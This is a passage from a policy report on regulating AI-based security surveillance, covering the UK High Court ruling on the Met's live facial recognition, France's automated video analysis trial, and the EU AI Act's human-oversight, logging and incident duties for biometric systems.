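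The claimants' expert, Martin Utley, first estimated that hotspots and the routes into them covered 85% of London. The Met replied that hotspots covered 25% of the city, and that police could physically place cameras in only 7.6% of it. Utley then counted only roads and paths, which lowered his estimate to 62%. His figure is still far above the Met's 7.6%, partly because the Met seems to have measured hotspot roads and pavements as a share of London's whole area, including gardens and the Thames.

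On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim. It refused to admit Utley's reports, because the size of the area a rule covers does not show whether the rule is arbitrary. The court took "operational experience" to mean the force's collective knowledge, applied to a specific test, not an officer's hunch. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) emphasises that the policy's limits on why, where and against whom police use the cameras work together, along with the duty to assess whether each deployment is proportionate.

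The claimants objected that nothing stopped police from looking in north-east London for someone who lived and offended in the south-west. The court accepted that some categories, such as people wanted by the courts, need no connection to the location. It reasoned that once police have a valid reason to scan a crowd, adding names to the list does not intrude further on the innocent people being scanned. That is true of the scanning itself, but the laboratory's tests show that a longer list produces more false alerts, which increases the risk that police will stop an innocent person by mistake.

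### What the court left undecided

The court's answer was convincing, but the question was narrow. A policy can be clear about when police will scan the public and still allow too much scanning. The legal scholar William Page points out on the media law blog Inforrm that the court never considered whether the Met's use of the technology was necessary.

The question of discrimination also remains open. The court accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could fail the legal test, but said the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk. The law firm CMS, in *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, takes this to mean that a properly evidenced claim might succeed. A natural starting point would be that eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, but a claimant would also need evidence about who was scanned and who was on the lists.

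The claimants pointed out that several watchlists from 2023 and 2024 were exactly the same size, and argued that the Met had reused them in different places. The court agreed that this was possible but did not decide the point because the claimants had not properly included it in their case. An inspector could compare two lists in minutes if they still existed, but police must delete each list within 24 hours. This rule protects the people on the list but also destroys evidence of any reuse. A permanent log of the reasons for including each category, with the number of people in it, would preserve some of that evidence without keeping anyone's photo.

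The court also declined to consider permanent cameras such as those in Croydon, or whether police might add facial recognition to ordinary CCTV, because it would not speculate about future uses. Its ruling therefore gives the Met limited support for a network of fixed cameras. Thompson has said he intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch is raising money for the appeal, but it is unclear whether a court has given him permission.

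### The Home Office plan

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced a new legal framework, after a consultation that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out plans for an independent oversight body that would take over and expand the work of existing regulators. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the framework would apply in England and Wales and cover other public bodies that use biometric systems for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work.

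William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but lists the details it lacks in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). The table sets his questions beside the Home Office's proposals.

| Home Office proposal | Webster's questions |
|---|---|
| An independent body to monitor compliance, with power to seek a court injunction in extreme cases | What will meaningful oversight look like in practice, and will the body have enough resources? |
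| A law requiring police use to be proportionate and led by intelligence | How will anyone measure necessity and proportionality? |
| Rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race | Who will decide whether a technology works and is acceptable, and how will national standards emerge? |
| A statutory code of practice for police | Which safeguards will be in the act itself, and which only in the code? |
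| A separate statutory code for businesses | How will anyone enforce it? |

The injunction is the strongest new power, because it could stop a force from using the technology at all. But the oversight body would have to persuade a court first, and the Home Office intends this only for extreme cases. Most problems will be smaller, such as a badly compiled watchlist or a threshold that suits one location and not another. Inspectors can correct these only if they can demand records and order changes, so the power to audit, which Webster asked about, matters more to everyday oversight than the injunction.

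The proposed test for using the cameras also looks weak. Police would have to believe that wanted people "could be present in an area", which they could say of almost any large railway station. The British Transport Police trial would probably have passed this test. A stricter rule could require a force to estimate beforehand how many people on its list it will find, then compare that with the result. A force that expected dozens and found none would have to explain why before it used the cameras again.

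Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, wants police to obtain outside authorisation for each deployment, except in emergencies, when they could start at once and apply within 24 hours. It borrows this from the EU's law on AI. At present the Met authorises its own deployments. An outside check would slow the police down, but it could prevent an unjustified deployment, whereas an injunction would usually come after one. For planned operations at known hotspots, a day's delay would probably do little harm.

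Independent bias tests would be useful, especially for police forces that choose software without the Met's resources. But testing the software cannot detect bias in the watchlist or in the choice of location, either of which could help explain the Met's false alerts. The oversight body would therefore need results from live deployments as well as laboratory tests. Official approval could also make it harder to hold the software's maker responsible for errors, as it has for makers of aircraft autopilots.

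The new body would have to work alongside the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The ICO's *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) says that data protection law must remain central to governing biometric technology. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reports that in August the ICO called on police to follow its recommendations. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation* describes the current rules as overly complex. If the new body and the ICO do not agree on who handles what, a force could receive conflicting instructions and a person with a complaint might not know where to send it.

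The code for businesses goes beyond the original consultation, which dealt only with law enforcement. Page (2026) had argued in *Two cameras, two rules* that new laws must also cover private bodies, since shops and police both scan people in public places. A shop that wrongly flags a customer can humiliate them and turn them away without involving the police. But supervising thousands of shops is much more complicated than using an injunction against a police force, and the Home Office has not explained who would inspect the shops or what penalties they would face.

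### Compensation for people wrongly stopped

The government intends to put the framework into law through the Police Reform Bill. On 17 November 2026, Webster was still waiting for ministers to lay the bill before Parliament, so no published text showed whether it would provide compensation for people whom police stop after a false alert. The Home Office's announcement of the plan does not mention compensation.

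English law already gives some of these people a claim. Anyone the police detain can sue for false imprisonment without having to prove carelessness, and the police must then show that the detention was lawful. The chief officer is liable for unlawful conduct by the force's officers, and damages come from public funds. In this respect Thompson was better placed than many of the Americans wrongly arrested after database searches, who first have to overcome an officer's qualified immunity.

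The claim is much less useful after a short stop. A person who agrees to answer questions for a few minutes may not have been detained, and even a successful claim could cost more to bring than it recovers. Data protection and human rights law also allow compensation, but the claimant has to show that the police broke the law, and a false match alone does not prove that. The six people officers spoke to for less than five minutes in the year to September 2025 would probably struggle to recover anything.

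Gikay (2026), of Brunel University, proposed in a response to the consultation that the government create a single complaints and redress mechanism for people affected by the technology. This would suit people stopped briefly better than a lawsuit, particularly if they did not have to work out whether the force, the software or the watchlist was at fault. The cost should be small if the Met's figures are typical, since ten false alerts a year would produce at most ten claims. The oversight body would also learn from complaints how long stops last and what police demand from people who say they are not on the list, neither of which the false alert rate measures.

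Parliament still has time to add such a mechanism. On 25 November the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including live facial recognition. In *New inquiry* (2026), the committee asks what governance would keep police use proportionate and maintain public confidence, and invites evidence until 3 February 2027.

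## France's time-limited trial of automated video analysis

Several French cities, including Nice and Marseille, bought software that analyses video from street cameras before France had a law written for it. In 2022 the data protection authority, the CNIL, concluded that police could not use such software in real time without a specific law. Parliament adopted one in April 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics, and the president signed it on 19 May. Article 10 allowed the software only as an experiment, which would end on 31 March 2025 after an evaluation. Parliament has since revived the experiment and extended it to 2030.

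### What Article 10 allows

Under the original law, the software could protect only sporting, recreational and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the evaluation that the law required, lists the eight situations that a government decree lets the software flag:

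- an abandoned object
- the presence or use of a weapon
- a person or vehicle moving against the normal flow
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement, such as a surge
- a crowd that is too dense
- the start of a fire

The software may not use facial recognition or any other biometric identification, and it may not automatically link its results to other databases. The rule on human control, reproduced in an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, allows the software only to draw attention to one of the listed situations. Its alerts cannot by themselves justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. These limits rule out the mistaken identifications behind the arrests in Detroit and Reno, but not an error like the one at Kenwood, where the software mistook an object for a gun without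 identifying anyone.

The prefect, who represents the state in each département, must authorise each use and check that it is proportionate. Under the 2023 law, an authorisation lasted at most a month. The CNIL gave an opinion on the decree. It receives a copy of each authorisation, and each operator must send it a commitment to comply with the rules. The CNIL does not approve individual deployments, but it can act against unlawful use. In December 2024 it gave the interior ministry and six municipalities formal notice to correct failings in their use of BriefCam, a program for searching recorded video, which falls under separate rules.

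The Conseil constitutionnel (2023), France's constitutional court, upheld the trial with a reservation. Under the law, a prefect "may" end an authorisation once the reasons for it no longer apply, but the court held that the prefect must do so immediately. The court also relied on the law's limits on which events could be covered and how long each authorisation could last. Parliament later loosened both limits.

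### Seventy sites and 800 cameras

The software first ran operationally on 19 April 2024, at a Black Eyed Peas concert near Paris. By the end of the year, four operators had used it at 33 events. At its widest extent, the trial covered about 70 places and about 800 cameras. The table uses the Comité d'évaluation's figures. RATP runs most of the Paris metro, and SNCF is the national railway.

| Operator | Events | Most cameras at once | Cost committed by January 2025 |
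|---|---|---|---|
| Paris police | 14 | about 190 | €222,000 |
| RATP | 8 | 300 | €385,000 |
| SNCF | 7 | 300 | €238,000 |
| City of Cannes | 4 | 17 | €41,000 |

The total of about €886,000 is roughly €1,100 per camera. Wintics supplied the software to the first three operators, and another French company, Videtics, supplied Cannes. The trial therefore provides much more evidence about Wintics's product than about the technology in general.

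RATP put its reviewers in a separate room, where they checked each alert and contacted the security control centre only if the alert might be real. The control centre then decided whether to send anyone. RATP did this because the control centre had no room for extra screens, but the arrangement also kept unconfirmed alerts away from the people who could act on them. By contrast, fifteen people received the Kenwood alert.

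An alert showed the reviewer the camera, the time and the type of situation, but did not mark the part of the picture that had triggered it. A reviewer who has to find the problem unaided may be less likely to accept an alert without checking it. But finding one bag on a crowded platform takes time, and the committee listed the lack of a marker among the factors that affected performance.

### Which tasks worked

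The committee judged both how accurately the software detected each situation and how useful the alerts were to staff.

| Situation | Technical performance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden area | Satisfactory overall | Clearest benefit |
| Movement against the flow | Satisfactory overall | Clearest benefit |
| Excessive crowd density | Satisfactory overall | Limited |
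| Crowd movement | Uncertain | Limited |
| Abandoned object | Uneven | Limited |
| Start of a fire | Very unsatisfactory | Very uncertain |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory | Very uncertain |

Weapon detection was also uneven. The tasks that worked best mostly require the software to find or count people within an area that staff have drawn on the camera's view. To flag an abandoned bag, the software also has to work out whether the owner has left, and a bag beside a seated traveller can look much like an abandoned one. Fall detection failed at the more basic step of recognising people. In the Paris police's preliminary tests, the software confused people with any object of similar size in the street, and it raised so many false alerts that the police never used fall detection in live operations.

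The software's usefulness also depended on location. The Paris police got more use from it at Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing venue, where cameras watched a closed-off riverbank. Almost anyone detected in an area that should be empty is worth checking. But a busy station contains thousands of bags, nearly all harmless, so even a small error rate can make most alerts false.

Some of the trial's safeguards made the software harder to improve. Operators could run it only around authorised events, which left little time to adjust it beforehand. Cannes had four days to calibrate it before the film festival, because an interior ministry representative had to be present each day. RATP wanted to work directly with Wintics on simulated crowd movements, but found the ministry's central control excessive. The software also did not learn from the cameras' video once in use, so operators could not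 rely on it to correct repeated errors by itself.

The software rarely led to an arrest or a formal report. SNCF staff wrote one report, on a person who had entered a forbidden tunnel. An alert about someone on the tracks at the Gare du Nord led to an arrest by police further along. RATP recorded no formal reports following alerts, and the Cannes municipal police made no arrests. These counts understate the value of software meant to prevent crushes and accidents, since success may mean clearing a platform without an arrest. But the Comité d'évaluation also found that the software led to very few interventions of any kind.

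The software was less useful during the Olympics than at ordinary events, because the organisers had deployed so many police officers, soldiers and guards that staff had less need of automatic alerts. This made the Games a poor test of the software, even though Parliament had justified the trial by their exceptional risks.

### What the evaluators could not measure

The evaluation committee had an independent chair, 13 independent members and 10 representatives of the services involved in the trial. The independent members included four legislators, two people chosen by the head of the CNIL and two chosen by the national academy of technologies. Both the independent members and the services' representatives approved the findings on technical performance. This makes the unfavourable findings more credible, since the services had reason to want a good result.

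The committee depended on the operators for its data. It repeatedly asked them to have people watch a sample of the video and compare what they saw with the alerts, which would have revealed missed detections. Only some operators did so, and only occasionally. The committee also wanted staff to stage intrusions and leave objects behind in front of live cameras. At Vaires-sur-Marne, committee members learned that the software had detected two police patrols in the forbidden area and asked whether it had missed any others. The police had not checked, but when they did, they found that no other patrols had been there that day.

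SNCF compared its alerts with incident reports and found no missed detections on the cameras and dates in the trial. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because incidents could easily happen outside the cameras' view. After difficulties at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, SNCF found that none of the cameras set up to detect crowding could have captured it. The cafeteria camera at Antioch High School in Nashville had the same weakness.

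### From 2025 to 2030

Parliament first tried to extend the trial to 31 December 2027, through an Assemblée nationale amendment to a bill on transport security. Supporters of the amendment argued that RATP and SNCF had received the software only in spring 2024 and needed more time to reorganise their work around it. The trial expired on 31 March 2025 while the bill was still before the constitutional court. On 24 April the court struck out the extension because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill, as the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the court.

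The trial then had no legal basis for almost a year. A law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Olympics revived it until the end of 2027, according to a summary in an Assemblée nationale amendment. By 20 May, senators were already debating another extension, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026). The extension was part of a public order bill known as RIPOST, which Parliament adopted in July. On 14 August, the constitutional court upheld most of the law but struck down several provisions, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

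La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that Article 50 extends the trial to 2030 and no longer limits it to events. Operators may also use the software around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed, permanently or because of exceptional circumstances, to terrorism or serious violence. Authorisations can last three months and be renewed while the threat persists. In September 2026 the interior ministry had yet to publish the list of eligible buildings, and it was unclear whether the evaluation committee would continue.

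### Does an expiry date discipline the system?

A Sénat report from the 2024–25 session gives the main case for continuing the trial. It found the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and leaned towards extending the trial. All four operators had welcomed the technology, and the evaluation committee had concluded that the trial, as designed and carried out, did not infringe civil liberties. The government says the renewal keeps strictly to the trial's original purposes. The evaluation gives some support to the government's decision to add permanent sites, as it found the software more useful when it runs for longer and when few police are present.

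Critics regard the trial as a way to make the technology permanent. Renaissance Numérique (2023), a think tank, called it a "pseudo-experiment" before the software was first used. La Quadrature du Net describes a strategy of "small steps", in which each extension accustoms the public to the cameras without a real debate about whether to have them. Green deputies (Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues) tried to keep the trial's end date at 2027, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software works. Another amendment proposed excluding the software from political and trade union gatherings, which were not on the original list of sporting, recreational and cultural events.

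The expiry date had some effect, because the trial stopped in 2025 and Parliament had to vote again to restart it. The law also led to the publication of unflattering results that the operators might otherwise have withheld. In 2024, RATP and SNCF cancelled tests of other video software outside the trial because the law did not allow them. However, the committee heard that some local authorities were still using unauthorised software.

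The evaluation had little influence on what happened next. The committee treated the choice between ending the trial, extending it and making it permanent as a political one outside its remit, and a procedural rule about amendments stopped the trial in 2025. In 2026 Parliament widened the trial before a second evaluation had taken place. The government's amendment also moved the deadline for the next evaluation report from 2027 to 2030, so operators could use the software at the new sites for years before Parliament received an assessment of those sites.

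The Sénat's reasoning could also justify extending the trial indefinitely, because a short trial on a few sites produces inconclusive results, which then justify a longer one. During the debate on the 2030 Games bill, a speaker in the Assemblée nationale's law committee supported an extension on these grounds while insisting that an experiment should not go on for ever. Parliament could have prevented this by deciding in advance what results would end the trial, making tests for missed detections compulsory, and setting a separate expiry date for each task. Detection of intruders might then have continued in 2025, while detection of falls and fires would have had difficulty meeting any reasonable standard.

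The trial has also become a model for using such software in shops. *Amendement N° CL28* (Midy, 2026) proposed letting shops use similar software against theft until the end of 2031, and a parliamentary committee adopted the text in January. A further amendment copied the safeguards of Article 10, including a published evaluation. This supports the critics' prediction that one trial would lead to others. But Parliament has not approved every step, since a joint committee of both houses removed Midy's proposal from the RIPOST bill. According to La Quadrature du Net, many shops use the software anyway, although the CNIL considers it illegal.

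### People harmed by a false alert

If guards wrongly stop someone after an alert, that person can ask the operator for the data it holds about them and ask it to correct or erase that data, but cannot object to the analysis itself. None of the safeguards that the Comité d'évaluation lists from Article 10 and its decree provides compensation. The person would have to claim under general law, for example that a public body was at fault or that an operator broke data protection rules, and a false alert alone does not prove either.

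Someone stopped by mistake might not learn that software was involved. SNCF's report on the person in the tunnel named the video operator who saw the offence but did not mention the alert, on the reasoning that a human had made the detection. That is defensible when the person was in the tunnel, but the same practice would hide the cause of a mistaken stop. A claimant could also prove that there had been an alert but have no footage to show that it was wrong. The law requires the software to record its alerts automatically, but RATP kept the trial's video for only 24 hours and most of its ordinary footage for three days.

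The interior ministry is legally responsible for the software during calibration, when staff draw the detection areas and set the thresholds, and the operator becomes responsible once the prefect authorises its use. If a badly drawn area led guards to stop the wrong person, the operator could blame the ministry's calibration, and the ministry could reply that the operator's reviewer should have caught the error. A rule requiring the operator to compensate the person first, then recover the money from the ministry or the maker, would spare that person the dispute.

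## The EU AI Act's duties to oversee high-risk systems

France wrote a law for one kind of software, but the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers almost every kind of AI across the European Union and sorts it by risk. It bans a few uses, imposes detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and imposes few duties on the rest. It bans live face matching by police in most circumstances and treats it as high-risk in the others. A gun detector like the one at Kenwood High School would probably fall outside the high-risk duties. Those duties, which include human oversight, were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed most of them to December 2027.

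### The near-ban on live identification by police

Article 5 bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. The term covers live facial recognition and software that identifies people at a distance by other physical features. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from a German regulator. It has exceptions for three purposes:

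- searching for missing people, or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying someone suspected of a listed serious offence, such as murder or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

The terrorism exception is the easiest to interpret broadly. Under the wording in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, the threat need only be "genuine and foreseeable", and police could argue that many large public events face such a threat.

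Even for these purposes, police need a national law that allows the use. They must also assess its effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and limit where, when and against whom they use it. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance, with the 24-hour emergency exception that Liberty wants Britain to copy. If the court or authority refuses after police have started, the police must stop and delete the data.

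London's deployments would have difficulty meeting these conditions because the Met's watchlists include people wanted for offences well below the EU's threshold. But tighter limits on when police may scan do not make a match more reliable. Shaun Thompson's brother was wanted after an allegation of grievous bodily harm, and the EU's list includes grievous bodily injury, so police in an EU country could have obtained permission to look for the brother and made the same mistake of stopping Thompson.

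The ban does not cover shops, casinos and other private operators acting on their own behalf, although data protection law heavily restricts their use of biometric data. It also does not cover searches of recorded images, for which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out a weaker rule. Police looking for a suspect in recorded footage must request authorisation within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. The detective who arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio used facial recognition to identify an unknown suspect, so the authorisation rule would probably not have helped him.

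Article 26 also bars police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output" of such a search. This rule resembles the American "lead only" policies, and police can satisfy it just as easily with weak additional evidence.

### Which systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. One entry, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, is remote biometric identification. The entry excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with a passport photo.

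| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Live face matching by police | Yes, where Article 5 allows it | Annex III lists remote biometric identification |
| Gun detector on school cameras | Probably not | It recognises objects, and no entry clearly covers it |
| Patrol robot that recognises no one | Probably not for its alerts | Only the software that keeps it from injuring people is likely to count, and machinery law governs that |

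Annex III's education entries cover admissions, grading, placement and cheating in tests. Its law enforcement entries cover tools such as lie detectors and software that predicts offending. None of these entries mentions weapons. The best argument for counting a gun detector as high-risk rests on an entry for systems that dispatch police and other emergency services or set their priorities. A detector that sent alerts straight into a police dispatch system might qualify. Omnilert's product fits less well, because people decide whether to call the police.

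A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. A gun detector seems to fit the Digital Omnibus's definition of a safety component, which partly covers those meant "to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety", but an ordinary security camera does not need such an assessment. The amendments exclude products that need outside assessment only for reasons other than safety, such as radio interference.

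A robot that reports intruders without identifying them is in much the same position. Adding face recognition would change this, but reading licence plates would not, since a plate is not a biometric feature. The software that stops the robot from running into people could be a safety component. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of the part of the Act that carries the full high-risk duties, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Those requirements will deal with health and safety, so they may do little for someone the robot wrongly reports to the police.

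If Kenwood were in the EU, the Act would probably not have required its school district to train reviewers, keep logs or report the incident. Most of the tasks in the French trial also seem to fall outside Annex III, so their safeguards come mainly from French law and data protection law. The Act requires every operator to support its staff's "AI literacy", but under the Digital Omnibus nobody has to guarantee a particular level.

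This narrow list gives too little weight to what happens after an alert. The false alert at Kenwood ended with four boys in handcuffs, while the Met's false matches in the year to September 2025 led at worst to short conversations. There are reasons to keep the list narrow, since identifying people in a crowd threatens everyone's anonymity in a way that looking for guns does not, and heavy duties on every camera program would cost a lot for little benefit. But the Commission can add uses to Annex III within its existing areas, and a gun detector whose alerts bring armed police is a strong candidate.

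A maker can also avoid these duties by declaring that a listed system is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work. Laux and Ruschemeier object that no authority checks this self-assessment before the system goes on sale, and that automation bias can make a supporting tool decisive. A face search company might argue that its list of candidates only prepares the detective's work. The Commission's draft guidelines would make that argument harder. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that, under the guidelines, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output.

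### What makers and operators each have to do

The Act calls the maker the "provider" and the operator the "deployer", and gives each a different part of human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the maker must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
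- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

For live face matching, this means reviewers must at least be able to see both images, understand the similarity score and reject the match. A display of "100 percent certainty", which the Reno casino's software reportedly showed, would be hard to reconcile with the duty to let reviewers interpret the output correctly.

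Article 26 requires the operator to follow the maker's instructions, to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them support. A reviewer who needs a sergeant's permission to reject a match arguably lacks that authority. The operator must also monitor the system, and must suspend use and inform the maker and the regulator if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

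The maker can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the operator to carry out. For example, it could instruct the operator to limit how many alerts one reviewer handles in an hour. The operator would have to follow that instruction, but Article 26 also leaves it free to organise its own resources, so the maker and operator could dispute how far an instruction about staffing is binding.

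Neither article clearly covers the failure at Kenwood, where reviewers overrode the alert and police came anyway. A court could hold that people cannot "effectively" oversee a system if their corrections never reach the responders. But the abilities listed in Article 14 concern control over the system, and a police force could argue that its radio procedures are a separate matter.

### Confirmation by two people

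Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The operator may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Under this rule, the guards at the Peppermill casino could not have stopped Jason Killinger on one colleague's word.

A recital, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, makes the rule easier to satisfy. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the two people may belong to different organisations, one may be the person using the system, and an automatic log of their checks can be enough. A police reviewer in a van and an officer on the pavement might therefore count as the two, if both compare the images before anyone approaches the suspect. "Separately" should also mean that neither sees the other's answer first, since people comparing faces are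 swayed by a colleague's verdict. But the recital also states that the rule should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays", which operators may cite to argue for a quicker check.

The requirement for a second reviewer does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. It is therefore weakest for police, whose mistakes can put someone in jail, and strictest for private operators, which can seldom lawfully identify people in public this way. Police can reasonably argue for an exception in emergencies. If a camera may have spotted an abducted child at three in the morning, waiting for a second reviewer could mean losing the child. But a national legislature could exempt every police use, not just emergencies.

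### Who answers for automation bias

Operators control many of the causes of automation bias, but the AI Act explicitly requires only makers to enable awareness of it. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this mismatch to EU product safety law, which focuses on whoever puts a product on the market.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading Articles 14 and 26 together. They argue that if automation bias is important enough for the law to name, the training and support that operators owe their reviewers should make them aware of it, as far as operators control its causes. This is plausible, but Article 26 never mentions the bias, and courts will have few chances to test the argument before the duties apply.

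The Act's allocation is also more defensible than the criticism suggests, because makers control some important causes of the bias, such as whether the reviewer sees only a verdict or can see that the score was close to the threshold. They can address other causes through instructions that operators must follow. However, a maker could write instructions that few operators can follow and then blame them for breaking those instructions.

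Awareness of automation bias is also a weak goal. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that makers will simply display a notice about it. They argue that Article 14 demands effective oversight, so makers should have to check whether their measures work. A claimant or regulator would still find a breach hard to prove, because one wrong decision rarely shows that the reviewer was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine reviewers' working conditions and records, such as time stamps that show how long each review took.

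Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, sees the same difficulty with the power to override. A regulator can see that an operator appointed and trained a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer can overturn the machine's decision in practice. Testing reviewers with planted errors would help with both problems. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system. Police could more easily justify the cost for face matching, where there are few reviewers and a mistake can lead to an arrest.

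Too much emphasis on automation bias could cause the opposite error, where reviewers reject correct results. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, so Laux and Ruschemeier warn that makers have an incentive to design systems that encourage such rejections. They interpret the Act's focus on this bias as a choice to tolerate human error so long as decisions do not shift to machines. In security work, that choice means police miss more of the people they are looking for.

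Private operators must also comply with data protection law, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an operator could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still break this rule. A shop whose guards eject everyone the software flags could be in that position, if a court considered the ejection serious enough.

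### Impact assessments, logs and incident reports

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems. An ordinary shop is exempt. The operator must describe whom the system is likely to affect, the risks to them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to the regulator. The Digital Omnibus lets operators save work by referring to an existing data protection assessment.

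This partly meets Ben Green's proposal that agencies justify an algorithm and prove that the oversight works before they use it. But Article 27 requires a description of the oversight, not evidence that it works. The public also has little chance to examine police systems, because police register them in a closed section of the EU database.

The logging rules are more demanding. A remote biometric identification system must automatically record when each use began and ended, which database it searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The operator must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Such logs might have shown whether the Met reused its watchlists in different places, a question the High Court left open. They would also help a person wrongly stopped by police to establish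 what the reviewers saw.

Under Article 72, the maker must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires the maker to report serious incidents to the regulator, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 if someone has died. An operator that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the maker, and then the regulator.

A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. An unlawful arrest after a false match could qualify, but a short, polite stop probably would not. Regulators may therefore hear little about ordinary false alerts unless they ask for the maker's monitoring data. Police may also withhold sensitive operational data from the maker. That exemption protects investigations and should not prevent a force from reporting how many of its alerts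 were false.

### When the duties apply

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on live identification by police, with its exceptions |
| 2 August 2025 | The rules on penalties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III, including face matching |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, and the matching rules for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

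The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. The two articles therefore probably have little effect on security systems before then.

Many systems will remain exempt after the high-risk duties begin. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a model before then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. A stadium could therefore install an old face matching product in 2029 without taking on the Act's oversight duties, while a police force using the same product would have until August 2030 to comply. The exemption gives makers a reason to launch products early and to describe later updates as minor. How long it lasts for a given product will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining the software as a significant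 change, since retraining can alter the error rates without changing anything the reviewer sees.

The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. Harmonised standards are specifications that European standards bodies write and the EU formally recognises. A maker that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Without one, makers have to work out for themselves what effective oversight requires. The Digital Omnibus also cites delays in guidance and in setting up national authorities. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on makers' monitoring plans, three months before the duties begin.

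Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies, so that makers have to keep up with new evidence. The standards also affect who checks the product. A maker of face matching software can assess its own compliance only if it applies harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications; otherwise, an outside body must assess it.

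### Who enforces the Act

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act. For police use of biometric systems, the enforcing authority must be the data protection authority or a similarly independent body. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office supervises makers that build a system on their own general-purpose AI model, but national authorities supervise the police forces and shops that use the system. A year after the Act's bans took effect, no authority had announced any action to enforce them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

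Breaking Article 5 can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, a guide to the Act's bans. Breaches of most high-risk duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%. The limit is normally the higher figure, but the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. A maker with a turnover of €20 million would therefore risk at most €600,000 for selling a face matching system that reviewers could not properly oversee.

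Each country decides whether and how far its regulators can fine public bodies. In some countries, a police force that ignores its oversight duties may face an order to stop but no fine. The Act itself provides no compensation for a person who is wrongly stopped. That person can complain to the regulator and, if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects, ask the operator to explain the system's role in it.

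## Security robots and drones that patrol without a pilot

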